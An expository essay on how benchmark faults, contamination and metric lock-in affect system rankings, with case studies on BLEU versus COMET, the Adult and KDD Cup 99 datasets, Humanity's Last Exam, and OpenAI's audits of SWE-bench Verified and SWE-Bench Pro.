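Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found label errors in 6% of the ImageNet images that researchers use for testing. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues report in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that correcting such errors can change how systems rank, especially those with similar scores.

Random errors should do little harm to a ranking. Suppose a test has two possible answers, a share *e* of its labels is wrong at random, and a system's true accuracy is *a*. The system gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong, so

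measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

With 10% wrong labels, systems with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better system still leads. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that if annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank systems is to collect only one label per item, because the same budget then covers more items.

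The argument fails if the errors follow a pattern that some systems have learned. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares scores on the original labels with scores on a new, more careful set. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the systems, but less closely among the stronger half. Several systems matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Once systems are more accurate than the original labels, they may gain further points by reproducing the labels' mistakes, and the ranking at the top becomes much less informative.

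Akhtar and colleagues' finding that 40 of 60 language benchmarks had documented problems therefore doesn't by itself show that those benchmarks rank models wrongly. That depends on whether the faults favour some models over others and on how close the models are.

### Why rankings of language models are less stable

Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks give reliable rankings but not reliable scores. But he thinks three changes have made the rankings less reliable for language models.

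The first is that developers no longer train on the same data. Every ImageNet competitor used the same training images, but language models learn from different collections of web text. One model may have seen much more material that resembles the test. Suppose that model A can truly answer 80% of the questions and model B 76%, but B has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. B then scores

25% + 75% × 76% = 82%

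and overtakes A. If both had memorised the same quarter, A would score 85% and B 82%, and the order would be right. In this example, B needs to have seen only about one question in six to draw level. Contamination thus works like the one-sided tuning in Fregonara's experiment, and it is most dangerous when it affects models unequally.

Contamination also affected earlier benchmarks. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 107 papers on evaluation failures, cites a finding that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates in the training set, and that removing the duplicates lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. But everyone had trained on the same duplicates, so nobody had better access to the answers.

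Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same task data before the test, so that all have the same preparation. Outside evaluators can do this only with models they can train. Hardt shows that unequal preparation is a serious risk, but he doesn't estimate how often it has reversed a published ranking.

The second change is that developers now combine many tasks into one ranking, which can depend heavily on the tasks chosen. Dehghani and colleagues showed this by recalculating the ranking of about 55 models from their scores on different subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, almost 60 different orders for the top three models, and about as many for the top five.

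Results in other areas were similar. On a suite of 19 vision tasks, the ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. By the measure that Dehghani and colleagues used, this means that the two rankings put roughly 20% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. Across 46 Atari video games, the average correlation was only 0.49.

These results are compatible with those of Recht and colleagues, who changed the test items but kept the task. Some of the variation in SuperGLUE rankings is probably noise, because many of the models were variants of one design and an average over four tasks is less stable than one over eight. But different tasks also measure different abilities, so the correct ranking depends on how much each task should count. A field that adopts a suite also adopts its makers' choice of weights.

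The way a benchmark combines results across tasks can also distort rankings. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and the lowest average rank wins. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A wins. Now add two weak models that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's average rank rises from 1.33 to 2, while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular suites can change the order of the top models. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this effect, but gives more influence to tasks on which scores vary widely.

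The third change is the use of language models as judges where human graders can no longer keep up. These judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a sample of human judgements, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best method improves the estimate no more than doubling the human sample would.

### Faults that new test items cannot reveal

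Many wrong rankings have causes unrelated to the age of the test, such as uneven tuning. In recommender systems, which suggest films or products, Liao and colleagues report that a well-tuned version of an old method beat all the newer ones in two studies. In research on measuring the similarity of images, most of the apparent progress came from better underlying networks and more tuning. Researchers had tuned their own systems more carefully than their rivals'. A new test would not correct this and might make it worse at first, because researchers would have to set up all the older systems themselves.

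A new set of items can also reproduce a fault in the old test. SNLI, once the standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, is an example. Dehghani and colleagues describe a finding that systems could often infer the right answer from only one of the two sentences, because the item writers had left clues in their wording. If the same kind of workers wrote new items under the same instructions, the clues would probably return. Systems that exploit them would do well again, and people could mistake the stable ranking for evidence that the old test was sound.

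GLUE may have influenced research in a similar way. Seven of its eight tasks involve comparing pieces of text, which suits transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody put as much effort into developing those designs.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat conclusions about performance on new items from the same source, performance on other datasets and progress on the broader ability as separate, each needing its own evidence. The experiment by Recht and colleagues mainly supports conclusions about new items from the same source, and ImageNot mainly supports conclusions about other datasets. To show that a field is keeping a test that measures the wrong ability, researchers need results from the work the test is supposed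 to represent, such as the power-line images. They can also use those results to start building a better test.

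## Metrics and datasets that stayed in use after their faults were known

An old test can still rank systems correctly, as ImageNet mostly did. In other cases, most researchers kept using a metric or dataset after colleagues published evidence that it was faulty. The best-documented case is BLEU, the word-overlap metric for machine translation. Researchers also kept using face datasets after their creators had withdrawn them, census data after a proposal to retire it, and a flawed dataset of network attacks from the late 1990s.

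### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It counts the word sequences that a system's translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. For sequences of *n* words, the precision is

pₙ = sequences that also occur in the reference ÷ all sequences in the system's translation.

A sequence earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, which researchers call clipping, a system could score well by repeating "the". BLEU combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

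BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP penalizes short translations, so that a system cannot raise its score by giving only the few words it is likely to get right. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is exp(1 − r/c) when *c* is smaller than *r*, and 1 otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the final BLEU score by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until next week because of the storm." One system writes "Because of the storm, they moved the meeting to next week." Another writes "The meeting was postponed until next year because of the storm." All three sentences have 11 words, so there is no length penalty.

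| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… moved the meeting to next week" | 8/11 | 5/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 32 |
| "… postponed until next year …" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 70 |

The correct translation scores less than half as much as the one that is wrong by a year. More extreme cases are possible. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) points out that a good translation may share only one word with the reference.

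Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, so much of this bad luck cancels out between systems, unless one kind of system words its translations differently from the reference. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that this happened to systems built from hand-written rules. These systems tended to get low BLEU scores even when they were strong, which may be why BLEU agreed poorly with human judges in most years from 2006 to 2012. BLEU's designers allowed for several references per sentence, which would reduce the problem, but in recent years researchers have used only one.

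### What translation papers reported

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems, published between 2010 and 2020 at the main computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it with no other metric and no human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1%, so papers came to depend more on BLEU while the evidence against it was growing.

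Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics during the decade and reported that these agreed with human judges better than BLEU did. Of these metrics, 89% were not used by any paper in the sample except those that proposed them. Only two, RIBES and chrF, appeared in more than two papers.

Effort can't explain this either, because once a system has translated the test set, calculating a second word-overlap score takes only free software and very little time. Marie and colleagues suggest that authors wanted to compare their results with earlier work, or that a difference in BLEU meant more to them than a difference in an unfamiliar score. Some reviewers also asked for BLEU.

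To compare their systems with earlier ones, authors increasingly copied scores from earlier papers. They rarely did this before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did in 2019 and 2020. Copying saves the work of running a rival system, but the comparison is fair only if both papers calculated BLEU in the same way, and often they did not. Marie and colleagues took the output of one Japanese-to-English system and prepared the text in several common ways before scoring it. The same translations scored 25.5 with the standard settings of SacreBLEU, a tool that Matt Post released in 2018 to make scores comparable, and 27.8 with a different treatment of punctuation and word boundaries. A Chinese-to-English system's score rose from 36.6 to 39.5.

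Those gaps are larger than the one- or two-point improvements that most papers report, so BLEU's main advantage over its rivals, comparable scores, was partly an illusion. But a network effect only requires authors and reviewers to think the scores are comparable.

### How often BLEU picks the worse system

Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings for pairs of systems from a 2019 contest. When one system led by one or two BLEU points, people judged it really better only about half the time. Even with a lead of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

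Earlier checks made BLEU look more reliable than it was because they included a few systems that were far worse than the rest. Almost any metric gives terrible translations low scores, so a few such systems can produce a high correlation by themselves. Across the 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without two outliers. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

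In the largest comparison, *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences to measure how often each metric ranks two translation systems in the same order as people do. Besides BLEU, they tested chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations.

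| Metric | Agreement on all 3,344 pairs | Agreement on the 1,717 pairs with a clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Where people saw a clear difference between two systems, BLEU scored the worse one higher in 203 cases, or about one in eight. COMET did so in about one in 29, and a random choice would be wrong half the time. In half of BLEU's 203 errors, the worse system's score was at least 1.3 points higher, enough for many authors to report an improvement.

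Kocmi and colleagues also looked for signs that BLEU had misled Microsoft's own developers, who sent a new model to human judges only if its BLEU score had improved. BLEU agreed with the judges on 99.4% of 161 pairs of successive Microsoft models, but on only 90.7% of 246 pairs comparing a Microsoft model with another company's. COMET's agreement was nearly the same on both sets, at 98.1% and 98.4%. The most likely reason is that the developers had already rejected the models on which BLEU and the judges would have disagreed, including some that were real improvements. The evidence is indirect, since nobody rated the rejected models, and models that pass such a filter may also be easier for any metric to rank.

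### How COMET came into use

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest for translation systems and, since 2008, another for the metrics that score them. Other metrics beat BLEU every time, but for more than a decade this made little difference to what researchers reported. The organisers' report *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", ranked BLEU last of 13 metrics that use a reference translation. That was also the first year in which nobody entered a new word-overlap metric, although most researchers had not yet stopped using the old ones.

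Few papers used the new metrics at first. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) counted the metrics used in 345 papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2020 and 2023.

| Metric | Papers, out of 345 |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 341 |
| COMET | 36 |
| chrF | 30 |
| BERTScore | 15 |
| BLEURT | 10 |

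All neural metrics together appeared in fewer than a quarter of the papers. The count pools four years, so it would hide a rapid rise in 2023. Later descriptions suggest that such a rise occurred. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) refers to the "current dominance of COMET in system ranking". *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, describes in the past tense a time when virtually every paper relied mainly on BLEU. These are specialists' impressions, not counts, and they don't mean that researchers have stopped reporting BLEU.

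Developers may have relied on BLEU less than authors did. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) examined successive versions of translation systems and found that their BLEU scores rose less steadily than their scores on other metrics. If developers had tuned only for BLEU, one would expect BLEU scores to have risen more steadily than the others.

COMET probably spread where so many other metrics had failed because it was much better. In the Microsoft data, switching from BLEU to chrF raised agreement with human judges by one percentage point, while switching from BLEU to COMET raised it by almost nine. By that measure, the field lost little by neglecting chrF. WMT's advice may also have helped COMET spread, but it came only two years after COMET, so the two effects are hard to separate.

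WMT's organisers also made the new scores easier to interpret. Researchers had years of experience with BLEU points but no similar sense of what a COMET score meant. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the lead needed on each metric for an 80% chance that human judges will also find a significant difference: 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for one version of COMET and 6.1 when the language model GPT-4.1 gives the scores. By this measure, a lead of one or two BLEU points was always weak evidence of a difference that human judges would find. The figures let researchers compare leads across metrics, and the organisers say they publish them to encourage people to stop using word-overlap metrics.

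### COMET's own problems

In the same 2025 contest, BLEU did better than COMET. Lavie and colleagues scored each metric by whether it ranked pairs of systems as human judges did and with similar statistical confidence.

| Metric | All systems | Without systems that developers had probably tuned to a metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
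| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.770 |

Some developers now train their systems to score well on COMET or similar metrics, or produce many translations and keep the one that such a metric scores highest. These systems then get higher COMET scores than human judgments warrant. BLEU wasn't affected because few people still tune for it. When the organisers left out the systems that had probably been tuned this way, the two metrics performed equally well.

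Even so, COMET no longer has the clear lead it had in 2021. The organisers chose longer, harder texts and many new languages, and they say they do not fully understand the result. Word-overlap metrics also depend heavily on good reference translations. BLEU's score was 0.151 lower in languages where the human reference was mediocre.

The worked example of lock-in assumed that a metric can tell better systems from worse ones for as long as people use it. COMET's record since 2021 suggests that a metric can lose this ability, much as a test set does, if enough developers optimise for it. WMT guards against this with human evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the automatic ranking of that year's translation systems was provisional because it might favour systems tuned to the metrics, and that human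 judges decided the official ranking.

COMET also covers only about 100 languages, and for thousands of others a word-overlap or character-overlap score may be the only automatic choice. Cavalin and colleagues argue that BLEU could work well for these languages if researchers scored each sentence separately and averaged the results. On data from 2023, this raised BLEU's correlation with expert ratings from 0.425 to 0.776. The gain is hard to believe because, in their experiments, the usual calculation was hardly more informative on a full test set than on a single sentence, which looks more like a software error than a property of BLEU. In the 2025 contest, BLEU did about equally well either way, getting 0.770 when the organisers averaged its sentence scores and 0.767 on a very similar measure that needed no averaging.

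### ROUGE in summarisation

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, has long had the same role in research on automatic summaries that BLEU has in machine translation. Its basic versions calculate the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the system's summary, so they measure coverage, whereas BLEU measures precision. ROUGE can still fail in the same ways. If the three sentences about the meeting were summaries, the version that counts word pairs would give the correct one 50% and the wrong one 80%.

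The problem should be worse in summarisation. Two translators of one sentence have to express the same content, but two people summarising an article may reasonably pick different facts. A low ROUGE score can mean that a summary is bad, that it is worded differently from the reference, or that it covers different facts. A learned metric can check a translation against the source sentence, but checking a summary against its source requires deciding which parts of a long document matter, and people often disagree about that.

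### Face datasets that their makers withdrew

BLEU's critics could only advise people to stop using it. The makers of a dataset can take it off their website, but some datasets have stayed in use even after that.

DukeMTMC contained video of pedestrians at Duke University, and MS-Celeb-1M contained photographs Microsoft had collected from the web. Their makers withdrew both datasets after objections, mainly that the people shown had not consented. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that such datasets still circulate and that hundreds of papers rely on systems trained with them. That figure does not separate papers written before the withdrawals from those written afterwards, so it can't show whether the withdrawals reduced use.

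Withdrawn datasets keep most of what made them attractive. Laboratories keep the copies they have, other people have reposted the files or made new datasets from them, and the published scores remain available for comparison. A dataset collected without consent can still separate good systems from bad ones. The harm falls on the people in the pictures and not on the researchers, who might gain nothing even if they all switched together. In that case the dataset's survival isn't lock-in, and a better test wouldn't be enough to end it. Someone would have to forbid the dataset's use, as a conference could by refusing papers that rely on it.

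### Adult and its replacement

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning has used Adult, a table of 48,842 people from the US Census Bureau's records for 1994. Models predict from facts such as education and occupation whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Researchers compare the predictions for men and women, or for people of different races, to see, for example, whether mistakes fall more heavily on one group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of papers that used Adult.

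The task in the UCI Adult dataset is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, using 1994 census data. That sum bought more than twice as much in 1994 as it does now, so the task has become odd. In August 2021, *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al.) offered new datasets for fairness research, including tasks close to the original, which made it easy for researchers to switch.

Some researchers kept using the original Adult dataset. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), which studied how deleting people's data from a trained model affects fairness, used Adult and two other old datasets. It described them as widely used and followed earlier papers in choosing which personal traits to examine. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) used Adult and two other datasets because they were standard, calling them a de facto benchmark while acknowledging their problems. It also ran three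 tasks from the new version of Adult.

That is a direct statement of a network effect, since the reason for including the dataset was that others had used it. Two papers can't show how common this reason is, or how far use of Adult fell after 2021. The work of switching is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The table is small enough for an ordinary computer to run most of the usual methods on it quickly, so an author who moved to the new data could re-run the rival methods too. Habit and readers' expectations seem more important.

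### KDD Cup 99 in intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system watches a computer network for attacks. In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network under attack, with DARPA funding, and recorded the traffic. Organisers of a 1999 data-mining contest turned the recording into KDD Cup 99, a table in which each connection has 41 features and a label.

Criticism of the underlying recording appeared as early as 2000, and several papers had added to it by 2009. One problem is repetition. According to *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018), the test data shrink from 2,984,154 records to 311,029 once the duplicates are gone. Another is the mix of attacks. In the version that *Building an Effective Intrusion Detection System using Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2019) describes, the test data have these records:

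| Kind of traffic | Test records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, which floods a network | 222,200 | 76.3% |
| Normal | 60,593 | 20.8% |
| Unauthorised access from another machine | 5,993 | 2.1% |
| Probing for weaknesses | 2,377 | 0.8% |
| A user gaining administrator rights | 39 | 0.01% |

A detector that recognised only floods and normal traffic would be right 97.1% of the time, even though it missed every probe and break-in. Break-ins from another machine are about nine times as common in the test data as in the training data, so a system could score badly on them because of this mismatch.

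In 2009 critics released NSL-KDD, a repaired version of KDD Cup 99 that removed the duplicates and made the task harder. The traffic was still no newer or more realistic. *Phases vs. Levels using Decision Trees for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2012) used NSL-KDD because there were so few public datasets, while conceding that it might not represent real networks. *Anomaly Detection Framework Using Rule Extraction for Efficient Intrusion Detection* (2014) listed the faults of KDD Cup 99 but used it anyway because the data were public, had labels, and made results easy to compare.

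Researchers kept using the data long after that. The 2019 paper on feature selection still calls KDD Cup 99 the most widely used benchmark in the field. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines* (2022) surveys work on one type of detector using the original and repaired versions. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that newer datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity have largely replaced the DARPA data in recent research. It does not recommend the old data, but notes that many recent studies still rely on them.

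These are examples, not yearly counts, but they suggest that researchers' reason for using the old data changed. In 2012 they had few other datasets to choose from, partly because real network traffic contains private information that its owners are reluctant to publish. Those who still use the old data now have alternatives. The repair may have prolonged the old data's use by removing the most embarrassing fault while leaving the others, as one would expect from David's account of patched standards.

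### Which of these cases were lock-in

The table applies the economists' four questions about lock-in to these cases.

| Case | Did early chance decide which standard won? | Does wider use make it more valuable to each user? | Was a better alternative known? | Could someone have organised a switch at a reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Possibly. It came before its main rivals | Yes | A slightly better one by 2015, a much better one by 2020 | Yes. Conferences could have asked for a second metric |
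| Withdrawn face datasets | Unknown | Probably | For the people pictured, any dataset made with consent | Yes, by refusing papers, though researchers might not gain |
| Adult | Unknown | Yes, by at least one user's account | Yes, from 2021 | Yes. Running both datasets is cheap |
| KDD Cup 99 | Probably not. It came from the first public data of its kind | Yes | Not at first, later yes | Difficult at first, later yes |

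The continued use of BLEU from 2020 to 2023 is the closest case to the remediable error that Liebowitz and Margolis doubted anyone could find. BLEU's fault was publicly known, COMET was free, and conference organizers could have changed the rules. The case is much weaker for the years before 2020, when the easy alternatives were only slightly better than BLEU.

Even then, authors weren't completely locked in to BLEU. Anyone could report a COMET score alongside it, and by 2023 some authors had. But a single author couldn't change which score reviewers and readers acted on.

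Changing a metric should be easier than changing a test set, because researchers can rescore an old system's translations without running it again. Kocmi and colleagues therefore urged researchers in 2021 to publish their systems' translations along with their papers. Without these translations, a researcher who wanted to compare COMET scores had to rebuild the rival system, while one who used BLEU could copy the published score. Publishing translations would have taken almost no effort and would have removed much of the reason to keep using BLEU.

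### Reporting the old score beside a better one

Using a faulty test does little harm if authors also report a better one and readers give it more weight. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, for example, reported results on both versions of Adult. In machine translation, by contrast, only about a quarter of the papers from 2010 to 2020 that Marie and colleagues examined supported BLEU with another metric or human ratings, and the share was below 18% in 2019 and 2020.

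Double reporting, in which a paper gives results on both the old test and the new one, builds up the published results a new test needs while still letting authors compare their work with earlier papers. But it also adds to the published results on the old test, which gives the next author a reason to include it too.

Reporting a second score does not change decisions that developers made before writing the paper. Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which models human judges would see, so a model rejected at that stage stayed excluded even if the paper later reported a better metric. A second score also lets authors emphasise whichever number looks better. Kocmi and colleagues recommended COMET as the main metric for everyone because they feared such "metric-hacking" if each group chose its own.

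They also recommended keeping an overlap metric as a second score, and the 2025 contest supports this. When developers tune their systems to COMET, a metric they aren't tuning for can reveal problems. chrF suits this purpose better than BLEU because it needs no more computation, works in any language, and agreed slightly better with human judges in both 2021 and 2025.

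## How AI developers replaced their headline tests

Translation researchers relied on BLEU for two decades, but the companies that build large language models have changed their headline tests much more quickly. Headline tests are the ones whose scores appear in launch announcements and in system cards, the technical documents these companies publish with new models.

### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

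The best-known general tests of language models have each lasted between about one and four years.

| Test | Released | Early best score | Later best score | Time from release to later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 68.9 | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | Over 90% (by January 2025) | About 4 years |
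| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | About 39% | 94.6% (April 2026) | 29 months |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | About 90% (by January 2026) | 19 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) | 22 months |
| HLE-Diamond | 2026 | 68% (October 2026) | – | – |

Systems overtook the average human score on both GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years. MMLU lasted longer, partly because GPT-3, the best model when MMLU was released, got fewer than half of the questions right. MMLU-Pro made the same kind of test harder by offering ten answer choices instead of four. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access.

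The tests overlapped, and the time each one lasted did not steadily shrink. How long a test lasts depends on where scores start as well as how fast models improve. Scores on MMLU-Pro started at 72.6%, which left little room for improvement.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents its test, HLE, as the final closed-ended academic exam for AI. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this filter, and 2,500 remained after further review and corrections.

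Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the filter is unfair to the models the organisers used for it. Suppose two models can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally good. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the filter would still make the first models to take the test look weak and later ones look much better.

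The filter cannot account for all of the low early scores, because 22 of the 55 models on Scale Labs' leaderboard score below 10% and only a handful of models took part in the filtering. But the rise from 8% to 74.2% also exaggerates progress because the 8% is for a model working alone, while the 74.2% that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports is for a model with tools. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%. Some of the gap between that score and 74.2% may come from tools, and some from which models Scale Labs has run.

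HLE's makers have prepared two replacements. One is a continually updated version, which Scale Labs describes as the version to move to once models reach the highest score the original's faulty questions allow. The other is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists the original HLE as a legacy test in its catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*. When the company ran HLE-Diamond in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, so the new test started with far less room for improvement than HLE had.

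### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the main test of whether models could do a programmer's work. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Other coding tests of the time mostly set short puzzles to solve from scratch. Epoch AI, a research group, says SWE-bench Verified comes closer to an engineer's job, which involves navigating a large body of existing code.

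OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for safety as well as for comparing products. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, it counted autonomous programming as a sign of risk. But some of the tasks seemed impossible, which would make models look less capable than they were. In one, a user reported that a software library ignored a setting. The hidden test passed only if the fix also displayed a warning with exact wording that wasn't in the report.

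OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove such tasks. They hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. They chose 500 of the rest, including as many of the longest as they could.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set's larger share of quick tasks does not fully explain the gain, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. One would expect this if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, because the projects were public.

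SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches. By early 2026, however, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

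| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Hidden tests check for features that the task never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% |

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test, were faulty. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to that limit. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate can't be generalized to all 500 tasks.

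Some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole field gained in the previous six months. In one case the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the task didn't mention. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that the project had added this option in a later version.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions, and one gave a fix word for word, including a programmer's comment. This is strong evidence that some of the answers were in the models' training data. It can't show how much that raised their scores, because GPT-5 had the answers and was trying to draw them out, which doesn't happen when a model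 takes the test.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, and had already been reporting scores on it for some months.

Other organisations only partly followed OpenAI in moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center set up the new test and reproduced OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4. Anthropic reported results on both tests when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the old test "Flawed" but still lists it, and Epoch upgraded the software it uses to run the test in the same month that OpenAI dropped it. The test's creators also still host it.

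Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access. Both are above 83.6%, the highest score that OpenAI's audit implies a model could get if it failed every faulty task. The models may have remembered hidden requirements or guessed them from the style of the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. Anthropic checked for memorised tasks and found that Opus 4.7 kept its lead over its predecessor when those tasks were excluded. So the test could still show that one model was better than another, even though its scores were hard to interpret.

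### What happened to the replacement

SWE-Bench Pro stayed useful for less time than the test it replaced. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, so OpenAI had recommended the test for only four and a half months.

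In this second audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, then AI agents and human engineers reviewed them separately. The agents' review, which a researcher checked, counted 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249. Most faults made tasks unfairly hard, but some tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

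Apart from the tasks with lax tests, about 23% to 25% of the tasks had flaws that could make correct solutions fail. A model that failed all of these would score at most about 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%. As with SWE-bench Verified, models were passing tasks that reviewers thought they shouldn't be able to pass. In February, OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, so memorization may explain less of the result here.

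Both benchmarks had similar faults because they took their tasks from the history of software projects. A programmer on such a project writes a test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to judge every possible solution. Checking the tasks after collecting them removed many of the bad ones but not the cause of the faults. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

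### How long a saturated test stays in the tables

A developer can add a new test to a results table without removing an old one, so saturated tests tend to leave the tables gradually. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

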